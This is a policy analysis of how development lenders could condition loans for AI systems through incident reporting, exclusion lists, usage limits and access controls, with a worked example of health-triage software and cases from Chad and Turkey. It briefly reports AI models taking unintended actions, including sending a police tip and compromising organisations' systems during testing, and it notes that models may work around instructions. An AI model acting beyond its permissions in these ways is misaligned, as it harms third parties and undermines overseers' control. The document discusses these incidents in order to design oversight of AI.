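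The existing rules would probably not have required anyone to report the tip. It injured nobody, so it falls outside California's main triggers. Its effect would also be hard to call "significant" under the World Bank's clause, since the spam filter blocked it. Anthropic disclosed it anyway in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), as one of several cases that it judged to have had minimal impact.

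### Who reports, and to whom?

The police had the tip in their records but no way of knowing that an AI model had written it. Victims of more serious incidents can also be unaware. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two organisations had not noticed the models' activity in their systems until Anthropic told them. A clause that bound only the ministry would miss such incidents, because the ministry wouldn't know about them unless the vendor told it.

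The ministry's contract should therefore require the vendor to notify the ministry and the lender at the same time, so that neither has to wait for the other. The vendor should keep its logs for at least two years and let the evaluator take its own samples from them. The vendor should also pass on, within a day, any warning it receives from the frontier developer about the model that the triage system uses, though it probably can't make the developer send such warnings.

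Others usually need an incident report more urgently than the lender does. IFC knew about the mercury four days after the spill, but it could not treat anyone in Choropampa. For the triage system, the vendor or ministry should first tell clinics to stop relying on the faulty label, then tell the health regulator and any patients it may have harmed. Other countries that use the product should also hear about the fault, and the lender is well placed to tell them if it finances their clinics too.

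The ministry could publish a summary every three months, leaving out patients' names and security flaws that the vendor hasn't fixed. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report for similar reasons and at their request. For a severe incident, the lender should be able to appoint outside investigators without the vendor's consent. The Yanacocha inquiry went ahead because the mine and its owners asked for it, and a lender can't count on a vendor to do the same.

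### Would penalties keep people quiet?

A vendor that would lose its contract for reporting an incident has a good reason not to report it. Suppose a fault would cost the vendor $200,000 to fix once reported, and the lender would withhold the next $2 million licence payment if it caught the vendor hiding the fault. A vendor that cared only about money would report the fault if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 10 percent. If the lender also withheld the $2 million for reported faults, the same vendor would never report one.

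Aviation regulators in the United States have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the information. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty, although it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

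A lender could offer something similar by promising not to suspend the loan, demand early repayment or withhold a licence payment because of an incident that the ministry and vendor reported on time and were fixing. Hiding an incident or knowingly giving a false figure would be a separate breach, for which the lender could use any of its remedies. The ministry would also have to ensure that nurses were not dismissed for reporting problems. Patients would keep any right to compensation because they were not party to the agreement.

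The protection could not be complete. If a report showed that the software was missing half of all heart attacks, the clinics would have to stop using it, and the vendor would probably fail its next annual test and lose the licence payment anyway. Vendors with the worst products would therefore still have the strongest reason to hide incidents. The lender would need information from people who don't depend on the vendor, such as nurses, patients who complain and the evaluator who samples the logs. These sources would also make vendors more likely to be caught hiding incidents, which would make honest reporting the better choice for more of them.

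### How easy would it be to adopt?

Incident reporting is probably easier to adopt than independent evaluation or limits on use. Borrowers already accept the 48-hour rule, and the Bank already has forms, grades and a procedure for corrective plans. Reporting doesn't delay the first payment, so staff under pressure to lend have less reason to resist it. It also doesn't require scarce evaluators before the project begins, although someone at the lender would have to understand the reports well enough to grade them.

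The Bank's current incident form has boxes for events such as deaths, pollution and dam failure, so a ministry would have to report faulty software under "Other". In the next AI loan they negotiate, Bank staff could use the commitment plan to require reports of wrong automated decisions, data leaks and unauthorised actions, without waiting for the board to change policy. Imposing duties on the vendor would take more work, because the ministry would have to include them in its call for bids and some vendors would object to sharing their logs.

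## Could a lender limit how a financed AI system is used?

Lenders already refuse to finance some activities, limit how other projects operate, and bar some contractors who fail in their duties. They could do the same with AI systems. Such limits would be harder to enforce than a testing or reporting requirement, because a ministry can copy software or find a new use for it years after the lender has stopped monitoring the project.

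### Exclusion lists

EBRD's exclusion list has 13 items, including forced labour, asbestos, fur farming and the force-feeding of ducks and geese. It will not "knowingly" finance any of them, directly or through a local bank. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a multilateral development bank based in Beijing, began with a list of 14 items in its *Environmental and Social Framework* (2016). They include tobacco, gambling, logging in old-growth forests, and weapons, "including paramilitary materials".

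These lists have more force than guidance notes. Under AIIB's *Directive on the Environmental and Social Framework* (2026), the exclusion list is part of the bank's policy, and AIIB's founding agreement requires every operation to comply with that policy. FMO, the Dutch development bank, writes its list into its contracts, so a client that starts an excluded activity after signing a contract breaches it.

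EBRD's list, AIIB's 2016 list and the current lists of the EIB and the French Development Agency (AFD) do not mention AI, surveillance, spyware or autonomous weapons, but some of their general wording would cover certain uses of AI. AFD's *Exclusion List* (2022) rules out projects whose purpose or approach is inconsistent with human rights, and AFD can withdraw if it finds an obvious breach after the project has started. However, AFD requires the banks and funds it works with to apply only four of its exclusions, and the human rights exclusion is not one of them.

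The European Investment Fund (EIF), the part of the EIB Group that invests through funds and local banks, once refused to support software intended to help people enter data networks illegally (EIF (2010)). That clause is the closest match to spyware. *Excluded NACE Codes*, from the Czech bank Komerční banka, repeats the clause and lets the bank rely on borrowers' own statements for at least one of its eligibility checks. If the bank checked the software clause that way, it would depend on borrowers to disclose that their software was intended for illegal access. EIF has since dropped the clause and now restricts equipment "dedicated to military/police use".

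The EIB has also narrowed its exclusions. In 2022 it refused to finance projects that limited "people's individual rights and freedom" or equipment dedicated to military or police use (EIB (2022)). After European leaders called for more defence spending in March 2025, the EIB set out to keep its defence exclusions "as limited as possible in scope". Its April 2026 list omits the general wording on rights and excludes military and police equipment only outside the European Union (EIB (2026)). Counter Balance, a campaign group that monitors the EIB, had warned that a related plan to lift the cap on defence lending would allow unlimited finance for surveillance technology.

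The table shows how existing wording might apply to four uses of AI.

| Use | Closest wording | How a project could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon that chooses its own targets | "Weapons", in the lists of AIIB, AFD and the EIB | A supplier sells the software separately, as a navigation tool |
| Face recognition for police | Police equipment outside the EU, in the EIB's list | A transport department buys the cameras and shares the pictures |
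| Spyware | Software for illegal entry into networks, in EIF's 2010 list | A government makes it legal for its police to use the software |
| Scoring citizens by their political views | Projects inconsistent with human rights, in AFD's list | The government introduces the scores after the loan closes |

Lenders could add clearer items to their exclusion lists. AIIB added coal to its list in 2022, although in practice it had long refused to finance coal. AFD reviews its list about every five years, so the next review should come around 2027. European development lenders also share an exclusion list that dates from September 2011, according to Finnfund's *Exclusion list*. A single change to that list could affect several lenders.

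An exclusion works best for a use that no safeguard would make acceptable, such as software for tracking journalists. It would work badly for general-purpose models, because the same model that helps a nurse write a letter can help a criminal write a fraudulent one. Even a firm ban can have exceptions. IFC (2007) allows a "reasonableness test" when a project would have a significant development impact but the country's circumstances call for an adjustment to the exclusion list. EIB (2026) lets defence funds put up to a third of their invested capital into businesses involved in weapons, provided those businesses are in the EU or a few neighbouring countries.

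### Operating limits and disqualification

An operating limit lets a project go ahead within set bounds. Many lenders use the World Bank Group's Environmental, Health, and Safety Guidelines, which set performance levels that a new facility can generally reach with existing technology at reasonable cost. For example, they limit noise near homes to 55 decibels by day and 45 at night, so a factory beside a village can run all night if it stays within the lower limit.

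Lenders can also leave risky activities out of a larger programme. When AIIB pays a government for results instead of for particular purchases, its staff must exclude every activity in the highest risk category. In a hospital modernisation programme, staff could similarly accept AI that schedules appointments but exclude AI that decides who gets surgery. If a project changes materially after approval, EBRD must appraise the change and add any safeguards it requires to the project's documents.

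After the Uganda road case, the World Bank introduced a two-year ban for contractors who neglect their duties on sexual exploitation and abuse. The ban applies to large construction contracts where staff consider the risk of abuse high. An independent dispute board decides whether the contractor and its subcontractors met their duties to prevent and respond to abuse. If they did not, the Bank can bar the company from Bank-financed contracts anywhere. The company must show that it can meet those duties before it bids again.

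Such a ban would hurt more if other lenders joined in. Devex's *Development banks formalize joint corruption campaign* describes an agreement under which five banks, including the World Bank, ADB and EBRD, can each bar a company that any one of them has barred for corruption. A similar agreement on AI could worry a vendor that sells health software across Africa and Asia.

### Four limits for the triage loan

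The health ministry in the earlier example is buying AI triage software for 200 clinics. Its loan agreement could include these limits:

> 1. The ministry uses the system only to help staff decide how soon to see a patient. It does not use the labels or records for policing, immigration control, insurance or decisions about who qualifies for free care, and does not pass them to anyone who would.
> 2. Only a nurse or doctor who has seen the patient may refuse them treatment, send them home or move them down the queue. The system may move a patient up the queue by itself.
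> 3. The system starts in 20 clinics, expands to 80 after one month and reaches all 200 after three, if the evaluator approves each step.
> 4. The ministry switches the system off in every clinic within a day if a monthly check finds that it missed 25 or more of 600 emergencies. It switches the system off at once if the system acts outside its permissions. The system stays off until the evaluator approves its return.

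A government might later be tempted by any of the banned uses. A ministry that has recorded the symptoms of 3 million patients a year holds information that insurers would pay for and police would like to search. The lender should name these uses before the data exists and before anyone depends on income from it.

Requiring a human decision adds little work at first, because a nurse sees every patient anyway. A clinic will face pressure to drop the requirement when it is short of nurses and the software seems good enough to send people home by itself. A tired nurse may also accept every label without thinking. The evaluator could check for this by measuring how many of the wrong labels nurses accepted. If they accepted 98 percent, the software would be making most of the decisions in practice.

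The staged rollout limits the damage from errors that the tests missed. The trial of 20,000 visits could have missed a dangerous error that occurs once in 6,700 visits. Twenty clinics see about 25,000 patients a month, so such an error would occur about four times in the first month, compared with about 37 times in 200 clinics. The chance of at least one case in the twenty clinics that month is about 98 percent, though somebody still has to recognise it.

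Delaying the rollout can also harm patients. Suppose nurses miss 4 percent of emergencies without the system and 2 percent with it. The 180 clinics still waiting see about 6,750 emergencies a month, so each month of delay means about 135 more missed emergencies. On these figures, a slow rollout would do more harm than the error it was meant to catch, so the first stage lasts only a month.

For the monthly check, doctors could take 600 patients whom hospital and death records show to have been emergencies, and look up how the system labelled them. The acceptance test's limit of 20 misses in 600 would be too strict for a check that the ministry repeats every month, because a good system that misses 2 percent of emergencies would have about a 12 percent chance of exceeding it at least once in a year. With a trigger of 25 misses, that chance falls below 1 percent. If the true miss rate rose to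 5 percent, the check would have about an 85 percent chance of detecting the increase in the first month and about a 98 percent chance within two months.

Switching off the software is safe only if the clinics can manage without it. The tests already require staff to be able to return to paper triage within five minutes, but nurses who haven't used paper for two years may be slow and make mistakes. The ministry could have each clinic practise paper triage for one day every three months.

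A lender could bar the vendor from bidding for contracts for removing the human decision from the software or ignoring an order to switch the system off, though the dispute board would need a member who understood software. But the ministry itself would commit most breaches of these limits, for instance by giving records to the police, and a lender cannot bar a ministry from bidding. The lender would have to suspend the loan instead, which might hurt patients.

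### Why the limits slip

In the NYU International Organizations Clinic's *Submission for the Review and Update of the ADB Safeguard Policy Statement* (2022), law students and their teachers used two ADB projects to explain why the bank's safeguards fitted digital projects badly. In one, ADB was paying for an AI model that would turn satellite images into advice on crops and coastal land. In the other, it helped to finance Kacific, which provides satellite internet across Asia and the Pacific.

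The clinic's first complaint was that ADB often described digital projects too vaguely for anyone to assess their risks. Project documents included promises to reduce poverty or improve gender equality, but no explanation of how the technology would do so. ADB often approved only a concept and left bidders to design the system later, under contracts that the public could not see. A lender can't write a precise limit for a system that nobody has designed. If the triage loan had been for only "digital tools for better health", the ministry could have argued that selling data to insurers qualified.

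Harm can also appear after the loan has closed. Digital loans tend to be short because lenders want repayment before the technology becomes obsolete, but people keep finding new uses for the data. The clinic gave the example of satellite data collected to plan land use, which insurers could later use to raise farmers' premiums and a government could use to target particular communities.

Under the rules at the time, ADB did not accept complaints about a project more than two years after the loan or grant closed, so a patient whose insurer obtained her records in the third year would be too late to complain. EBRD's own monitoring also lasts only while the bank has a financial interest in the project, so a company can end it by repaying early.

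Digital systems also cross borders. Kacific's satellite depends on ground stations run under contracts with other companies. The clinic pointed out that governments whose citizens rely on the service are not parties to those contracts and may not know their terms. The triage vendor might also store patients' records in a third country, where a court not bound by the ministry's promise to the lender could order the company to hand them over.

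The people affected can also change as the system spreads. ADB's old policy identified affected communities mainly by how close they lived to the project. The clinic contrasted this with a cable failure in the Mediterranean that cut off internet users in the Middle East and India. The triage system would affect patients at 20 clinics, then at 200, and perhaps later in a neighbouring country that bought the same product. A limit that protects "patients of the project clinics" would leave out patients in that country, so the clause should protect anyone whose records the system uses or whose care it affects.

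A case in Myanmar combines several of these problems. Tan reports in *European development funds aid repression in Myanmar* that British, Norwegian and Danish development lenders have earmarked almost $40 million since 2019 for Frontiir, the country's largest internet provider. After seizing power in February 2021, the army began using Chinese-supplied tools to track its opponents online and arrest them. Finance Uncovered, a group of investigative journalists, has alleged that Frontiir hosts one such system. Even if the allegation is true, an exclusion list would probably not have stopped the first investments, because development lenders routinely finance internet access.

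### Updates, copies and reuse

Unlike a dam, a triage system can be copied in an afternoon and used elsewhere. If a ministry gives a copy to a prison service, the lender has not paid for the new system and may never hear of it. The clinic raised a similar concern that others could reuse a project's data and models for unintended purposes.

Updates cause a different problem, because a limit that names a product can lapse when the vendor renames the product or merges it with another. A new version may also gain abilities that the contract did not foresee, such as ordering medicines. The triage limits avoid some of this because they describe what the ministry may do with the labels and records, whatever software produces them. The contract should also state that the limits apply to every copy, every later version and any model trained on the clinics' data.

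This wording helps only if the copies can be traced. If the vendor built its system on a model whose weights anyone can download, the vendor could stop supporting a forbidden copy but could not switch it off.

### Data-centre tenants

A data-centre owner often rents out space, power and cooling and leaves the tenant to run its own computers. The tenant may be a cloud company that rents those computers to thousands of customers. Someone who uses a model to generate fraudulent emails may therefore be three contracts removed from the development lender.

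Exclusion lists are poorly suited to this arrangement. AFD's ban on weapons applies to a business only if weapons make up more than 10 percent of its turnover. A data-centre owner that rents space to a drone maker would count that income as rent, so it would probably pass however much space the drone maker took. EIB allows its clients to be involved in weapons as long as EIB money does not support that work, which is hard to establish when all tenants share a power supply.

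The data centre's owner could place some limits on how tenants use AI. It knows who its tenants are, how much electricity they use and whether they have installed AI chips. It could ban specific uses in the lease and end the lease if a court or regulator found a breach. IFC already requires the owner of the Bangkok data centre to set environmental requirements for tenants, which is a precedent for adding terms about AI.

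But the owner cannot see which models a tenant runs, and most tenants would refuse to let it look because their own customers expect privacy. High, steady power use might suggest that a tenant is training a large model, but it would not reveal what the model can do. Cutting the power to stop a dangerous model would also shut down everything else on those servers, possibly including a hospital's records. The owner may also depend on one big tenant's rent to repay its loan, which makes it reluctant to threaten that tenant. A lender would do better to agree the terms before the owner signs its first lease, and to make the tenant responsible for what its own customers do.

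### Making the limits last

The NYU clinic proposed that borrowers write a digital infrastructure plan before a project starts, covering both immediate and long-term effects, and revise it throughout. It also wanted ADB to disclose the contracts that affect people's rights and wellbeing. Unlike a fixed clause, a plan can adapt when new groups of people start using a system. The clinic preferred such plans to specific obligations on each project, but a ministry that can revise its plan can also remove an inconvenient limit. The triage loan would need both, with the banned uses in the agreement and the rollout details in the plan.

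Longer covenants, like Ethiopia's twenty-year ones, would solve part of the timing problem. The triage limits could last until the ministry stops using the system and deletes or transfers its records, and the lender could accept complaints for as long. But in the later years the lender would have no money left to withhold, and it would need to budget for staff to read reports as late as 2040.

The vendor's licence could forbid the same uses, and the vendor could refuse to renew it after a breach. But few vendors want to accuse a paying customer of misconduct, so the licence would be more effective if the evaluator could also require the vendor to act on a breach. The restrictions would lapse if the ministry changed supplier, unless the next licence contained the same terms.

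Access controls are more dependable because they work without anyone having to notice a breach. The vendor could give each clinic its own account and activate it only when the rollout reaches that clinic. The system could have permission to read a patient's symptoms but no connection to police or insurance databases. These restrictions must operate outside the model. Withholding a database password is safer than telling the model not to open the database, because the model may misread the instruction or work around it.

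Whoever controls the system also has power over the clinics. The NYU clinic warned that governments can become locked into a cloud provider's terms, and a foreign vendor with a remote off switch could shut down triage during a dispute over money. Giving the government full control is also risky. Cambodia, one of the countries that ADB's satellite project was meant to help, had threatened legal action against a network of villagers who used satellite images to document illegal logging. The ministry and the evaluator could each have the power to switch off the triage system, while any new use of the records would need the consent of both.

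A domestic law or health regulation would last longest because it would still apply after the loan closed, and it would also cover copies that the loan never paid for. Nigeria's data protection law, for instance, does not depend on the identity loan that helped bring it about. The ministry could write the bans into regulations before the system reached its last clinics, while the lender could still withhold licence money. A later government could repeal the regulations, but in many countries it would have to do so publicly.

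## Would borrowers accept AI conditions or find money elsewhere?

Governments would probably accept an AI condition that placed little burden on them, because development loans are cheap. They would be more likely to give up the loan if the condition delayed the project for long or stopped them doing something they badly wanted. Chad and Turkey both agreed to strict conditions, failed to meet them and lost their lenders, but Chad kept its oil income and Turkey built its dam.

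### Chad's oil revenue

In 2000 the World Bank Group agreed to support new oilfields in southern Chad and a pipeline through Cameroon to the coast. Chad was one of the world's poorest countries and had a long history of internal conflict. A consortium led by ExxonMobil would not build the pipeline without a multilateral development bank as a partner, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). The World Bank and IFC provided only about 9 percent of the expected $3.7 billion cost, but the companies' insistence on having a development bank involved gave the two institutions more influence than that share suggests.

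The Bank used this influence to control how Chad spent its oil income. Under a law Chad passed in 1999, the oil companies would pay Chad's royalties and dividends into an account in London. Chad had to save 10 percent for future generations, give 5 percent of the royalties to the oil-producing region, and spend most of the rest on priorities such as health, education and roads. A committee that included four civil society representatives had to approve the spending.

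Oil began to flow in late 2003, much earlier than expected, and the price then rose sharply. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90 percent of it from oil. Chad also faced rebels at home and many refugees arriving from Darfur. In 2005 it asked the Bank to relax the law. The Bank refused, and on 29 December Chad rewrote the law anyway. It abolished the savings fund, used the $36 million in it to cover the budget deficit, and made security a priority sector.

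A week later the Bank suspended payments on all its loans to Chad and froze withdrawals from the London account. But the oil companies temporarily stopped paying into the account at Chad's request, with a waiver from the Bank. One person told the evaluators that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". In July 2006 Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on priority sectors, not counting security, and the Bank accepted the end of the savings fund. In 2007 it spent only about 58 percent, mainly because military spending had jumped.

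The Bank then asked Chad to repay early, and on 5 September 2008 Chad finished paying back $65.7 million, less than two weeks' government revenue. In a statement reproduced in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008), the Bank conceded that its arrangements for the project "were not working".

The Bank probably could not have kept Chad's oil in the ground. The evaluators thought that once prices rose, companies would almost certainly have built the pipeline without the Bank, perhaps a year or two later and with weaker environmental protection. They also thought Chad had spent more on priority sectors than it would have otherwise. But the programme failed in its main aim of reducing poverty, and Chad's record on corruption and the rule of law got worse. The evaluators mostly blamed the government's lack of commitment, while the government blamed the security crisis.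 GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* reports that Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, thought it "would have been better to leave the oil in the ground".

The oil companies' environmental terms for building the pipeline held up better than the spending rules. IFC, which had lent to the companies, kept monitoring those terms after the Bank left. This is a reason to place AI duties on the vendor as well as the ministry, since a vendor may keep to its terms after a government changes its mind.

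### The Ilısu dam

The Ilısu dam stands on the Tigris in south-eastern Turkey. In 2006 a group of European companies planned to build it with loans that the German, Austrian and Swiss export credit agencies would insure. *Annexes to the Report on Resettlement* repeats an early estimate that about 52,500 people would have to move.

The export credit agencies set about 150 requirements for Turkey's Ilisu Dam, covering resettlement, the environment and cultural heritage and based partly on World Bank standards. In *The Ilisu Dam in Turkey and the Role of Export Credit Agencies*, Eberlein, Drillisch and colleagues (2010), who had campaigned on the dam themselves, call this the first case in which such agencies tried to apply specified social and environmental conditions.

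Competition affected the decision from the start. Turkey said it would begin a new tender if the agencies did not give final approval by the end of March 2007. Campaigners took this as a threat to give the contract to Chinese companies, and German ministers said competition with China was a factor in their decision, according to International Rivers' *European ECAs May Support Problematic Turkish Dam, Cite China Threat*. The agencies gave their approval in March.

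Turkey should have met all 35 resettlement requirements by March 2007, but independent experts who visited the valley at the end of that year found that work on 26 of them had not begun (Committee of Experts-Resettlement, 2008). Turkey had done or partly done the other nine, some only on paper. Those were the nine that the agencies had wanted done before they gave final approval. After giving it, the agencies had much less to bargain with.

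Officials had meanwhile started taking land in the villages nearest the site, without finding anywhere for the farmers to go. Owners in two villages brought 449 court cases over the price, and in nearly all of them the courts ruled that the state had offered too little. The experts thought the delays happened mainly because the state water agency was working without help from the ministries that should have shared the job, and because few officials knew the World Bank's resettlement rules.

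In December 2008 the agencies told the companies to suspend their contracts and gave Turkey 180 days to comply. The day after the deadline, they ended their cover. In their joint statement, *Ilisu Project/Turkey* (2009), they acknowledged "some significant improvements" but concluded that Turkey had not met the requirements in time.

Turkey's environment minister had already promised to build the dam with the country's own money, according to AFP's *Turkey pushes ahead with dam projects despite objections* (2009). Turkey took about nine months to replace some of the €1.2 billion credit. In April 2010 the Turkish bank Akbank agreed to help finance the dam, according to *Turkey to build disputed dam despite Euro snub* (2010) from BankTrack, which campaigns on bank finance. That June the Austrian company Andritz signed new contracts worth €340 million, according to BankTrack, so it still supplied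 the dam even though Austria had withdrawn its guarantee.

The Ilısu Dam's reservoir flooded the ancient town of Hasankeyf in 2020, and the authorities forcibly resettled its people, the German broadcaster DW reports. The dam reached full power the same year. President Erdoğan put the total cost at about $2.64 billion, including resettlement (*Turkey inaugurates Ilısu Dam*, in Hürriyet Daily News).

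When the agencies left, they stopped insuring a project whose resettlement they knew was going badly, but the people in the valley also lost the outside experts who had been checking on it. The dispute may have had some effect on private lenders. Akbank's head, Suzan Sabancı Dinçer, told a newspaper that the bank would consider the environment in future projects. Turkey could proceed without the agencies because its own banks were able to lend, much as India could afford to finish Sardar Sarovar after giving up the rest of its World Bank loan.

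### Do rival lenders weaken conditions?

Exits like these are rare. Rival lenders may matter more often during negotiations, when a government can use another offer to ask for easier terms.

Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, looked for this effect in loans to 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013. Hernandez counted the conditions on each country's World Bank projects and tested whether the average fell in the year after the country received more aid from China. Data on Chinese aid came from media reports and began in 2000. The model controlled for debt, income, growth, democracy and voting at the United Nations, as well as for lasting differences between countries and changes that affected all of them in a given year.

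The published summary gives the result as 15 percent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. This is hard to take literally, because a country whose Chinese aid doubled would have almost no conditions left. In a 2015 working paper, Hernandez reports a more believable figure of 16 percent fewer conditions when Chinese aid rises by one log point, or to about 2.7 times its earlier level. If a country's Chinese aid rose from $10 million to $27 million, a World Bank loan that would have had 15 conditions would have 12 or 13.

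The effect is modest and not very robust. It disappears in one version of the model that leaves out most of the control variables. It also appears mainly in low-income countries, although Hernandez had expected richer borrowers to bargain harder.

The data also leave out borrowers that refused a programme altogether. After its civil war ended in 2002, Angola turned down a programme from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that would have required more transparency. Instead, it took a $2 billion Chinese loan secured on oil. Angola is one of the paper's clearest examples of a borrower choosing another lender, but the database has no World Bank conditions for it, so it could not affect the result.

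Other researchers disagree about China's influence. Maroof's *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* separated binding conditions from progress targets and also found that China was changing how the Bank provides aid in Africa. Clark and Dolan's *Pleasing the Principal* (2021) found no effect from Chinese aid, according to McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency*. Clark and Dolan did find that countries that vote with the United States at the United Nations have to make fewer reforms.

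McLean argues that a threat to turn to China works only if the Bank believes it. Borrowers that both received more Chinese aid and shared China's foreign policy positions accepted fewer conditions, particularly on transparency, accountability and the courts. These are the reforms most likely to threaten an authoritarian government.

All of this work concerns policy conditions, such as reforms to taxes or public companies, not safeguards. Counting conditions is also crude, since a count treats a new audit law and a routine report as equal. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter et al., 2025) makes a similar point about the most prominent studies. So a lender cannot use this research to estimate how many borrowers would refuse a software test. If McLean is right, though, a government would fight harder against a requirement to publish its police force's use of face recognition than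 against a requirement to measure a clinic's error rate.

Established lenders sometimes have the stronger position. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion deal to exchange minerals for Chinese infrastructure. It later cut the loan to $3 billion because the larger loan would have disqualified it from debt relief, which was worth more.

### The borrower's sum

Suppose a government can borrow $200 million from a development lender at two percentage points below the market rate. It would save $4 million a year in interest. If it repaid the whole sum at the end of ten years, those savings would be worth about $31 million today, at a discount rate of 5 percent. If it instead repaid a tenth of the loan each year, the savings would shrink along with the debt and be worth about $18 million.

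The loan may have other benefits, such as free expert advice or more confidence among private investors. The government does better to borrow elsewhere when the cost of the condition, minus these benefits, is more than the interest the loan saves. If the condition costs $40 million and the other benefits are worth $15 million, the net cost is $25 million and the government should stay with the lender. If the other benefits are worth only $5 million, the net cost is $35 million and it should borrow elsewhere.

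AI evaluations are cheap by this measure. The tests and annual retests in the triage example cost $1 million in total, but waiting for them could cost far more. Suppose a new system would save the government $24 million a year by stopping duplicate payments. The tests and reports cost $2 million, and the loan's other benefits are worth $5 million. The table shows how much better off the government would be with the development loan than with a loan at the market rate, or with a rival lender's loan at one percentage point below that rate.

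| Delay caused by the condition | Cost of the condition | Gain over a market loan | Gain over the rival's loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $34 million | $18 million |
| 6 months | $14 million | $22 million | $6 million |
| 12 months | $26 million | $10 million | Loses $6 million |
| 18 months | $38 million | Loses $2 million | Loses $18 million |

The government would accept about 17 months of delay if its only alternative were the market, but only about nine if it had the rival's offer. Nigeria's identity project ran 22 months late, though its data protection condition was only one of several causes. A lender that wants to keep its borrowers should therefore worry more about having the evaluator ready on time than about the evaluator's fee.

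Ministers weigh more than a loan's financial terms. A delay that pushes a popular service past an election can matter more to them than $10 million. A limit on use can also take away a power the government wants, such as the ability to search an identity database for its opponents. For Chad, control of a $2 billion income was worth more than anything the Bank could offer on a loan the size of Chad's.

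The sum also includes only the benefits that the government values. If the triage tests prevent deaths in remote clinics, a ministry that pays little attention to those clinics may put the benefit at almost nothing. A condition can therefore drive a government to another lender even when it is well worth having for patients.

### American and Chinese AI exports

In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete US AI systems. These "full-stack" packages include chips and servers, AI models, security systems, data tools and services such as cloud computing (Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*). The government began inviting groups of companies to propose packages on 1 April 2026 (DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026)). By July it had 78 applications, according to the Department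 of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

It is less clear how much cheap finance will come with the packages. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (October 2025) reported that companies in the programme would get federal loans, government investment and faster export licences. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) later described weaker support, in which chosen packages may get help from American officials, priority in licensing and referrals for federal financing. A referral does not guarantee a loan, so a ministry should not assume that an American package will come with a low interest rate.

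The terms the United States attaches concern security more than the people who will use the systems. Packages must include cybersecurity measures, which help to stop theft, and comply with American export controls and end-user rules, which help to keep chips away from buyers the US government distrusts. A triage system that missed half of all emergencies could still satisfy these terms. The programme also has a political purpose. Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt said in the April 2026 press release that it would help ensure that global AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values".

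McLean cites research that China prefers to lend through less transparent agreements, so a rival lender or a citizens' group often cannot read the terms a government has accepted. Hernandez notes that China and other newer donors rarely ask for policy reform but often require borrowers to hire their companies or pledge natural resources as security. A ministry that borrows from these lenders to avoid the World Bank's tests may therefore lose its choice of vendor. If a Chinese developer has released a model for anyone to download, a local firm can use it without an export loan.

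Borrowers could find another source for the AI system alone and keep the rest of the loan. A health ministry, for example, could borrow from the World Bank for its clinics and get the AI system from an American or Chinese exporter. Conditions that applied only to things the Bank paid for would not cover that system. The model clause for the triage loan therefore bars the use of an untested system in patients' care even if the ministry pays for it with its own money. A ministry might find this intrusive, but it would have to give up the money for the clinics and ambulances to escape it.

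Export credit agencies could also agree to ask for the same tests. Agencies in the OECD countries already share guidelines on environmental and social risks, which the three European agencies invoked at Ilısu. If these guidelines covered AI evaluation, an American, German or Japanese exporter could not win a contract by offering its government's finance without an evaluation. China is not an OECD member, so its lenders could still make that offer.

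### The case against AI conditions

Governments have some good arguments against AI conditions. Votes at the World Bank depend largely on shares, so a few rich countries have far more influence over its rules than the governments that borrow. An elected parliament may also reject an AI law, and a lender may then require much the same thing in a contract that most members of parliament never see.

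Rich countries also don't borrow from the Bank, so their own hospitals and ministries never face its conditions. If European governments voted at a development bank to require AI testing before the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI take effect, they would be asking a clinic in Malawi to follow rules they had put off for clinics at home. European medical device law already covers some of the AI software used in clinics, which weakens the comparison but doesn't remove it. A lender could answer the objection by requiring only what its main shareholders require of their own public services.

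The developers would also escape most of the burden. The ministry would have to arrange trials, report incidents and explain failures, while the foreign company that built the model would continue to follow its own government's rules. A condition would be fairer if vendors had to pay for repairs and supply their test results, though they might add some of the cost to their prices.

Clark and Dolan's finding adds to the suspicion of double standards. If countries that vote with the United States get easier loans, other countries will reasonably wonder whether an AI condition reflects the risk of a system or their relations with Washington. Publishing the criteria and applying them to every borrower would help reduce that suspicion.

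The argument about delay is partly about money, but it can also be about lives, as in the triage rollout. The risk to lives is a strong argument against long trials for systems already in use elsewhere with good independent results, but a weak one when the only figures come from the vendor.

### Why a borrower might want them

Some governments would have reasons to welcome a condition. It can protect people before parliament passes a law, as Ethiopia's guidelines on personal data did, and the loan can pay for an evaluator the country could not otherwise afford.

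A condition also helps officials bargain with vendors. Suppose a small country's health ministry asks a large foreign vendor for its logs and two months' notice of updates. The vendor can refuse, knowing that the minister wants the system running before the next budget. If the lender will not pay without those terms, the ministry can truthfully say that it cannot sign a contract without them. If several lenders use the same clause, the vendor would lose business in many countries by refusing.

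The same clause can protect the ministry from other parts of its own government. A health official who does not want to give patients' records to the police can say that doing so would put the loan at risk. Nobody in Chad's government had a strong enough interest in the oil rules to defend them when the money arrived. Before relying on a condition, a lender should find out who inside the country wants it and would defend it later.

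On balance, conditions are easier to defend when they give a ministry information or power it lacks than when they take a decision away from it. An independent test of triage software helps a ministry decide whether to buy it, but requiring a country to adopt a particular AI law takes a decision away from its parliament, even if the law is a good one.

### The ban on political considerations

The World Bank's founding articles forbid it to interfere in members' political affairs and require it to base decisions only on economic considerations. Other development banks, including the ADB and AIIB, have similar rules.

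The Bank has interpreted its rule more loosely over time. McLean writes that it at first supported only narrow legal reforms directly linked to the economy. In the 1990s, more donors came to believe that growth depended on sound institutions, and the Bank took on broader court reform. It has since required Nigeria to pass a data protection law, which suggests that it considers the safe handling of personal data part of its mandate.

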